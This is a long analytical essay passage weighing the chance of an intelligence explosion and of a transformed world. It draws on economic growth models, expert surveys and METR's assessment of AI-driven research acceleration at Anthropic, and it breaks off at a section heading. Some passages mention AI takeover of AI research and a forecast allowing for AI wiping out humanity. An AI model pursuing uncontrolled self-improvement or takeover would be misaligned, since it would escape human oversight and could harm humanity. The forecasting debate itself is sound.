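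### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing exponentially or faster until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. One of his reasons, that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, depends on the choice of prior. His other reasons are about growth itself.

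He warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep so far. In 1960 a well-known model of world population predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The model had fitted past data well, but growth slowed, and the population is now projected to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Research also tends to become less productive. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that machines would have the same problem, because ideas are getting harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

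That is a good reason to expect β to be positive, but it doesn't show that β is larger than λ. The chip example seems to support an explosion. To keep up the pace, the industry had to increase its research about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty-one times. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, the industry would have had far more researchers than it needed. But much of the extra money paid for expensive equipment, which AI researchers would need too.

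Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If you can speed up nine tenths of a process as much as you like but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. This applies to research that depends on building a power plant or running a long experiment. But a tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, and researchers can sometimes find a method that doesn't need the slow part.

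He adds that every growth process eventually meets physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they overheat if they use too much energy. But these limits apply to chips, not software. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while companies were training models with nearly 10^26 in 2025. If the brain estimate is roughly right, it should be possible to train a machine of human ability with a hundredth of the computing power those companies used, or less.

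His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

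This partly depends on the choice of scale. As Ord explains, the standard chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of winning of about ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so the chess results don't show that returns are too low for an explosion. Thorstad is right, though, that people who talk about machines a thousand times more intelligent than us should explain what they mean.

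Thorstad concludes that the singularity hypothesis deserves low credence, and he thinks its falsity should be uncontroversial. His arguments are strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude. They show that growth will slow down at some point, but they don't show that it will slow down soon after AI reaches human level, as a p(B|A) below 0.1 requires. If software improved a hundredfold in three years and then levelled off, Thorstad could be right that the singularity hypothesis is false, and step B could still have happened.

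### Chollet's case against the lone genius

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a widely read 2017 essay that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a mistake about intelligence. He thinks that no intelligence is fully general. A human mind is adapted to human life, and how much it can achieve depends on its body, surroundings and culture. Most of our problem-solving ability, he argued, is in books, tools and institutions, not in individual brains, and people with extremely high IQ scores rarely achieve much more than other capable people. No single person has ever designed a machine more intelligent than a human being, so he saw no reason to think that one slightly better artificial brain could start an explosion.

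This objection is strong against the idea of a single isolated machine that rewrites itself in a few days. It is weaker against the loop that Eth and Davidson describe, in which millions of copies of an AI work for a company with its own data centres and can draw on nearly everything that people have published. Such a workforce is more like a scientific community than a lone genius. The machines also need to be good only at AI research and whatever other skills improve along with it.

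Chollet's better argument is that science already improves itself. Scientists invent instruments, computers and methods that make later scientists more productive, but he thought progress had been roughly linear even though the number of researchers had grown exponentially. His example was physics, which he thought advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. He argued that each advance makes the next one harder to find, and that a larger community spends more of its effort on communication and coordination.

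If AI research worked like that, the loop would die out. But it is very hard to measure how much physics advanced in fifty years, and the answer depends on the scale, as it does in chess. Where people can measure progress in AI software, it has been much faster than linear. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months. Chollet also wrote in 2017 that mathematics wasn't advancing much faster than it had in 1920. That was reasonable then, but AI systems have since solved famous problems that had been open for decades.

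In later work Chollet defined intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. By that definition, a machine could get very good at the tasks researchers measure without getting much more intelligent. Ord makes a similar point about METR's measure of task length, which could rise without limit while a machine still learned slowly or lacked creativity. These arguments give good reason to doubt that rising scores alone amount to step B. They matter less after step A, because a machine that learned new skills much less efficiently than people do would arguably not have reached human level.

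Chollet's essay is therefore a reason to expect a slower explosion, spread across many machines and laboratories, and a person could reasonably lower p(B|A) from 0.5 to 0.3 because of it. To go below 0.1, they would have to be confident that the limits on human science also apply to AI researchers that laboratories can copy at will and run at high speed.

### Choosing not to build successors

Chalmers thought the choices of people or machines were more likely than diminishing returns to prevent an intelligence explosion. Governments might ban the research, most people might lose interest in it, or AI+ systems might decide that building more intelligent successors wasn't in their interest.

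His conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", but p(B|A) has to account for them. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody prevents it, and that there is a 30 percent chance somebody will, should put p(B|A) at 0.42.

When Chalmers discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Nielsen also thought important technologies rarely stay restricted for long. But governments could slow an explosion without banning AI. Eth and Davidson compare this with the pandemic, when many countries tightened their rules as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell, which kept the spread of the virus close to constant for long periods. Governments might do the same with AI and hold it to steady exponential growth.

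This may be the easiest way to defend a p(B|A) below 0.1. Someone who gives an explosion a 60 percent chance if nobody interferes needs to be more than 83 percent sure that somebody will stop it, while someone who doubts the returns to research and gives it 20 percent needs to be just over 50 percent sure. The restrictions would also have to last for the rest of the century in every country that could build such machines.

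## Whether superhuman AI would transform the world

Even if nobody stops an intelligence explosion and machines become far more intelligent than people, the world might not change enormously. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put the probability that it would, p(C|B), anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The person mentioned earlier who gave human-level AI a probability of 0.7 and a thirty-year explosion 0.8 put p(C|B) below 0.1, even allowing fifty years for the change.

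### A thousandfold gain

This person pointed out that we already have machines that outdo people a thousandfold or more. A computer can add seven-digit numbers perhaps a trillion times faster than a person. Such machines changed the world, but not beyond recognition, so the person asked why a thousandfold gain in intelligence should be different. The person also thought that a thousand people working together could do most of what a machine that intelligent could do, and that the rest wouldn't matter much.

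Others in the discussion replied that numbers can't always replace ability. A thousand children, or a thousand chimpanzees, can't do the work of one educated adult if the work depends on intelligence. Someone else added that human intelligence has already transformed the planet, citing the current mass extinction. The person answered that this extinction began about 15,000 years ago, so the change was hardly sudden. That is a fair point about speed, but people had to build their knowledge from almost nothing, while superhuman machines would start with everything we have written down.

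*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers a similar argument from economic history. Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers all changed how people live, but income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a good reason to doubt that a typical new technology will speed up growth, and they wouldn't expect even cheap fusion power to do so. A computer that adds a trillion times faster still leaves people to do all the other work, but Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could be an exception if it can do nearly everything people do.

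### Bottlenecks

Suppose a new kitchen takes a worker four days to design and four days to fit. If a machine does the design instantly, the worker can spend all eight days fitting and finish two kitchens instead of one. Improving the machine further won't raise output. In the same way, if half of all the work in an economy can't be sped up, making the other half infinitely fast only doubles output.

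This is the worst case, because every kitchen needs fixed amounts of both kinds of work. In a whole economy, people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, if AI can't do a fraction f of the work but can do an unlimited amount of the rest, and workers move to the jobs that remain, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

As in the earlier equation for labour and computing power, ρ shows how easily one input can replace another. The formula gives these increases:

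| Work AI can't do | Fixed amounts | ρ = −2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 11 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 128 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 3,200 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 36,000 times |

Some work will stay human because customers prefer people to do it. Computers play better chess than any person, but top players still make a living from tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5 to 10 percent of today's work is like this, and they consider a ρ of about −0.4 realistic. Even their pessimistic combination, 25 percent and a ρ of −2, gives an eightfold increase in output.

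These numbers are too high if AI can do only a limited amount of extra work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. The formula also doesn't show how long the increase would take. An eightfold rise in output over eight years is growth of about 30 percent a year, while the same rise over fifty years is about 4 percent a year.

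The last tasks to be automated raise output the most. In the fixed-amounts case, automating the first half of all work doubles output, and automating half of what remains doubles it again. If AI took over one percent of today's tasks every year, the first doubling would take fifty years and the second twenty-five, but going from 98 to 99 percent would double output in one year. Modest growth while AI does a third of the work is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when AI can do nearly all of it.

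### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. They ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and report it in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

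One set of questions assumed "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. No freelance programmer, paralegal or clerk can outdo AI, a model can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract, and robots can help in any home or factory. The AI must also be as cheap and reliable as people. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. If it happens, these are the median forecasts for the late 2040s, with participation at the start of 2050:

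| Group | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Adults in the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% | 57.7% |

For economists and AI experts together, that is about 4 percent growth and 55 percent labour force participation. Recent growth has been about 2.4 percent, and 62 percent of adults are now in the labour force. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the American economy grew by about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973.

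The economists' most common reason for expecting so little extra growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

This is probably the best evidence for a low p(C|B), but there are reasons for caution. The scenario describes machines that are better than people at most things, but not as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Karger and colleagues received completed surveys from only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted, and they suggest that the historical data on the survey page may have kept forecasts too close to past growth.

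Some of the forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the scenario. In 2024, generative AI helped with about 3 percent of American working hours. Under rapid progress, superforecasters expected that share to reach 33 percent by 2050, and economists expected 62 percent. If AI were as cheap and reliable as people at most tasks in 2030, it would be strange for people to do two thirds of their work without it twenty years later.

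In the survey, economists' differences over what AI of a given ability would do to the economy account for about 16 percent of the total variation in their growth forecasts for 2030, while differences over how fast AI will improve account for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16 percent may come from economists imagining the scenarios differently, but the gap is so wide that two economists could agree about steps A and B and still disagree widely about C.

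A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from June and July 2026, gives slightly higher numbers. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expected economic growth in rich countries to reach 5 percent in 2050, with a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent. The experts expected American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 with rapid progress, compared with 85 with slow progress. They expected life satisfaction to stay about the same however fast AI improves.

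### Models of explosive growth

None of the groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed forecast growth close to what some economic models predict. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year. At that rate, the economy would double in under three years, compared with more than twenty years at today's 3 percent.

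Growth has risen tenfold before, so thirty percent a year is less absurd than it sounds. According to the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. He explains much of this with a loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Since then, extra output has not produced extra workers. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because companies could use extra output to build more of it.

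Suppose an economy doubles its factories, machines and AI workers. Output should double too, because you could build a copy of everything. The economy can also put twice as much effort into research. Based on an estimate for the United States that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research effort lets technology improve by about 25 percent before progress falls back to its old pace. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Because output rose by more than the inputs did, the next doubling comes sooner, and growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If land or energy were so scarce that doubling everything else raised output by a factor of only 1.6, the total would be 1.6 × 1.25, or 2, and growth would no longer accelerate.

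Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a version with no new technology, in which growth passes 30 percent if an AI worker costs 15,000 dollars to build and the economy invests a fifth of its output. This version is much less convincing because it leaves out the cost of robots, and because the 15,000 dollars depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power at least 100,000 times lower than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used.

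If AI can do most or all human work, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they call any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. Davidson puts the chance at more than one in three. His overall estimate for explosive growth by 2100 is lower, at more than 10 percent, because such AI may not arrive in time.

The models may not apply so far outside the conditions economists have tested them in, as Erdil and Besiroglu admit. Records of ancient growth are poor, and many economists think growth jumped once, around the industrial revolution, without any loop. Step B also doesn't guarantee the workers that the models assume. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still be unable to do physical work, though superhuman engineers would presumably be good at designing robots.

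### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the loop had already started. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he argues that whether faster computers could make the whole economy accelerate depends mainly on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If it can't replace them easily enough, those inputs limit growth.

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online post about Nordhaus's paper, summarises his six tests. One test is whether productivity growth is speeding up, as it should when a singularity approaches, but it was slowing down. Another is whether the share of income going to the owners of capital is approaching 100 percent, as it should when machines do nearly all the work. (In 2025, workers in American businesses still received about 55 percent of the value they produced.) Nordhaus concluded that the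 singularity was not near.

Davidson accepts the lack of such signs as a reason to doubt that explosive growth will arrive within about twenty years, but not as a reason to rule it out later in the century. The tests are even less relevant to p(C|B), which concerns a world that already has machines far more intelligent than people. The economy of 2015 could have looked ordinary even if such machines will transform the world in the 2060s.

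### How fast people adopt new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor develop the economists' point about slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI, turning it into useful products, and getting people to use those products. A laboratory may invent something quickly, but people, organisations and laws take much longer to adapt to it. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers to make use of many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, with people staying in control and spending more time supervising it. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant.

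Their argument is persuasive for AI that people use as a tool, but superhuman AI, unlike electric motors, could redesign a factory. It could also run new companies that have no old habits to change, and these would take customers from companies that adapted slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a very capable AI would be better at getting round every bottleneck, so if one turns out to be easy to remove, the others probably will too.

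Governments could still hold AI back, but this has been difficult for technologies that bring large economic gains. From the 1780s, Britain tried to stop industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, but people smuggled both out, and it gave up in the 1840s. Davidson adds that a single country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough.

Some delays would remain no matter how intelligent the machines were. If doctors want to know whether a drug is safe after five years, they may have to wait five years. People might also refuse to let AI make important decisions because they don't trust it. Erdil and Besiroglu think such refusals could prevent explosive growth if they left humans doing about a quarter of all work and other work couldn't easily replace it.

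Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance that adoption will stay at a human pace even after step B. If you give explosive growth a 10 percent chance when adoption is that slow and a 70 percent chance when it is faster, the overall probability is 34 percent. Those two estimates can't produce a total below 10 percent, however likely you think slow adoption is. To go lower, a sceptic also has to argue that 30 percent growth would be unlikely even if adoption were fast, or that slow adoption would rule it out almost completely.

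### What counts as transformed

Much of this dispute is about where to draw the line. For someone who gives human-level AI 0.5 and an explosion after it 0.4, step B has a probability of 0.2. The probability of the singularity then depends on what C requires:

| Meaning of a transformed world | p(C\|B) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of at least 4% a year | about 0.8 | 16% |
| Growth of at least 30% a year | about 0.34 | 7% |
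| People are no longer the most capable minds | about 1 | 20% |

The 0.8 is a rough guess. Experts see about an even chance of 4 percent growth a year with AI that is merely better than people at most tasks, so the chance should be higher with machines far more capable than people. But 4 percent is too low a threshold for an enormous transformation, because the United States would have passed it in the 1950s and 1960s. At 30 percent, the economy would grow almost fourteenfold in ten years, and hardly anyone would deny that the world had changed. Someone who trusts the economists' forecasts more than the growth models could reasonably put the chance of 30 percent growth well below 0.34, and perhaps below Nielsen's 0.2.

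Nielsen later said he had the last meaning in mind. Step B practically guarantees a singularity in this sense, even if the economy hardly grows, but such a singularity would not necessarily transform daily life.

Growth is also an imperfect measure of change. Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI could alter the balance of military power or reshape the physical environment while official output rose slowly. One superforecaster in the Chicago survey gave −100 percent as the low end of the range for growth because AI might wipe out humanity. Extinction would transform the world more than any economic boom, but including it in a growth forecast lowers the average.

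Even the person who put p(C|B) below 0.1 expected drastic changes. They agreed that once machines outdo people at most jobs, people will get more than half their income from owning capital and land, and those who own neither may not survive. They didn't think this would make the world unrecognisable, because humanity had been in that position before. Most people would probably call these changes an enormous transformation, and by that standard this person's p(C|B) should be much higher than 0.1.

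## Whether high confidence in an explosion within a few years is justified

Nielsen's estimates for his sceptic and his enthusiast covered a hundred years. In November 2026, some well-known AI forecasters wrote that an intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027. That is a much stronger claim than saying one will probably happen within a century. A person can think an explosion is likely this century without thinking it is likely by the end of 2029.

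### A century and three years

Suppose you give an explosion a 50 percent chance within a hundred years and have no idea when in that time it would come. The simplest assumption is that the chance is the same every year. If the yearly chance is q, the probability of getting through the century without an explosion is (1 − q)^100. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives a q of about 0.7 percent, and the probability of an explosion within three years is

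1 − (1 − q)^3 = 1 − 0.5^(3/100), or about 2 percent

The same calculation for other starting points gives these results:

| Within 100 years | Within three years |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 8.6% |

The chance is surely not constant, because companies are putting far more money and computing power into AI now than they did ten years ago. If you give the century 50 percent and think a fifth of that falls in the next three years, you get 10 percent for those years. A much higher estimate needs evidence specific to those years. Raising the probability from 2 percent to 95 percent takes a Bayes factor of about 900, and raising it from 10 percent to 95 percent takes about 170.

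### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most important evidence of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work.

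METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

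Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also published by METR, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

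Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that once you include the models Anthropic has not released, it is no longer plausible that its Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise the same. Outsiders could easily have missed the change, because you can still argue for that view if you look only at public models. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

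METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks growth in the computing power used for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI's share may be smaller than 80 percent.

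### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

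Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, and people who have seen the evidence can reasonably be more confident than people who haven't. But METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Someone who knows only the public version should treat METR's conclusion as the judgement of careful people who saw the evidence. That judgement counts for a good deal, but much less than data that anyone can reanalyse.

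Some signs suggest that METR did not simply exaggerate. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

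### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) A model's capability depends on its software and on the computing power used to train it. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

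Better software in turn requires both research labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments grows as before, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the increase in labour at four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra estimates that by now each researcher may need to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

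A tenfold speed-up of every researcher would be extraordinary, but the calculation magnifies any error in the number it starts from. If it starts from 1.4, METR's estimate when it included all developers, software has to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times the labour instead of nine. The staff's own reports are separate evidence, though people may misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI.

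### Earlier forecasts of an acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

METR's doubling does not show that we are most of the way to that threshold, because the two figures measure different things. The pilot's question was whether effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power, would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

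If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in all, and it would have to grow a millionfold in two years to meet the threshold. At twice the old pace, it would grow only ten-thousandfold in two years, a hundredth of the threshold. METR's assessment compares benchmark scores at one company over about a year with a baseline from 2024 and 2025, and a given rise in scores need not match a fixed increase in effective compute. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, so the pace has to average three times the old one over 2027 and 2028. For example, double the old pace in 2027 and four times the old pace in 2028 would be enough.

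The participants also gave forecasts for imagined test results. If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the superforecasters' median rises to 18 percent, but the experts' hardly moves, from 20 to 20.5 percent. If a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers, the expert forecasters consider a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remain much more sceptical.

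The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent for every event and the experts' was above 18 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. But eighteen people are a very small sample, and on several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

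A larger survey, the fourth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, followed in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of fifteen and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the improvement was smaller than it looked.

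The panel also forecast when three companies with at most five employees each would be worth at least 10 billion dollars each, which would be one sign that AI can replace most of a workforce. The median expert gave this a 50 percent chance by the end of 2032 and a 5 percent chance by the end of 2027. These surveys are a reason to doubt a very fast explosion, but the reason isn't a strong one because most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, as *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also found.

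### The forecast of an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about a rapid takeover of AI research by machines, revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment came out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
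- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could do all white-collar work.

All the forecasters think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported in November, in *"I was seriously wrong"*, that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

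METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's change. Lifland and colleagues interpret it as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI and use several methods to estimate what comes next. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
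| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, given a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

The full model simulates how automation speeds up research, which then produces better automation. Lifland and colleagues ran it with many settings and kept only the runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. When they also required progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of those runs.

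The dates in the table agree quite well, but they are not independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic, so if METR or Anthropic's staff have overestimated the effect of AI, more than one of the dates will be too early. The full model has another problem, because in August even its most aggressive version put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4 percent. Keeping only the runs that match therefore discards more than 96 percent of them, and the forecast then depends on whatever unusual settings the remaining runs share. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

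The group's forecasts have also moved a lot in both directions. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the following April, Kokotajlo's median date for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, less than three months before the surprise, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident.

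The group's revisions are a reason to expect more revisions, not to dismiss the group, since good forecasters change their minds when they learn something. But a forecast that is likely to move by a year or more can't justify near certainty about 2027. The group's numbers are also less extreme than the post's subtitle, in which the explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "after all". A 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 leaves a 35 to 65 percent chance that it will not arrive by then.

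### Twice as fast is not yet a loop

An intelligence explosion requires AI to keep making AI research faster. METR has observed one change of pace, from one year's progress per year to about two, and several different futures could follow from it. These are three of them, measured in years of progress at the old pace:

| What happens to the pace | Progress by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| It falls back to 1.5 times the old pace | 4.5 years |
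| It stays at twice the old pace | 6 years |
| It doubles every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 | 14 years |

If the pace instead doubled after every two years' worth of progress, an explosion would follow within two years. The growth equation produces each of these paths with a different exponent, and we can't tell from a single speed-up which exponent is right.

The speed-up could also fade, because ideas get harder to find and AI has to provide ever larger gains to maintain the new pace. Anthropic has kept its faster pace for about a year, which suggests that the gains have been growing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence against a sudden stop, though Anthropic withheld the details and a year is a short time.

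People are also still essential to AI development. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

Even fully automated AI research might not lead quickly to machines that outdo people at everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment concerns only the automation of AI research, while people who expect a long delay usually expect it afterwards. Managing a hospital or negotiating a treaty gives few results that a computer can check, and an AI that excels at AI research may still have to gather experience in those fields only as fast as it becomes available. In the AI Futures Project's model, the move from superhuman research to superhuman general ability is one more research milestone. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck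 plausible but has not studied that debate enough to take a firm position.

Superhuman researchers might find ways to learn such skills from much less data, and then the delay would be short. But that is a further prediction, and a faster pace at Anthropic is only indirect evidence for it.

### Chips and power

Hardware is unlikely to provide the acceleration. Both groups in the 2025 pilot thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to speed up significantly. In the panel's fourth wave, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or about 17 percent a year. The International Energy Agency's projections run from 62 to 108 gigawatts. Computing power for AI can grow faster than the data centres' power use, because newer chips do more with each watt and AI can take a larger share of that power.

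Growth may even slow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that growth in computing power will start slowing around 2029. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. They found that by early 2026 AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for the slower growth.

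An explosion before 2030 would therefore have to come mainly from software. In Cotra's simple model, making software progress ten times as fast with an unchanged supply of experiments takes a hundred times the research labour, which AI might provide. In the stricter model based on American manufacturing, no amount of labour would be enough. Anyone nearly certain of an explosion by 2029 must be nearly certain that the stricter model is wrong, but economists have no data from AI research that could settle this.

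### A deliberate slowdown

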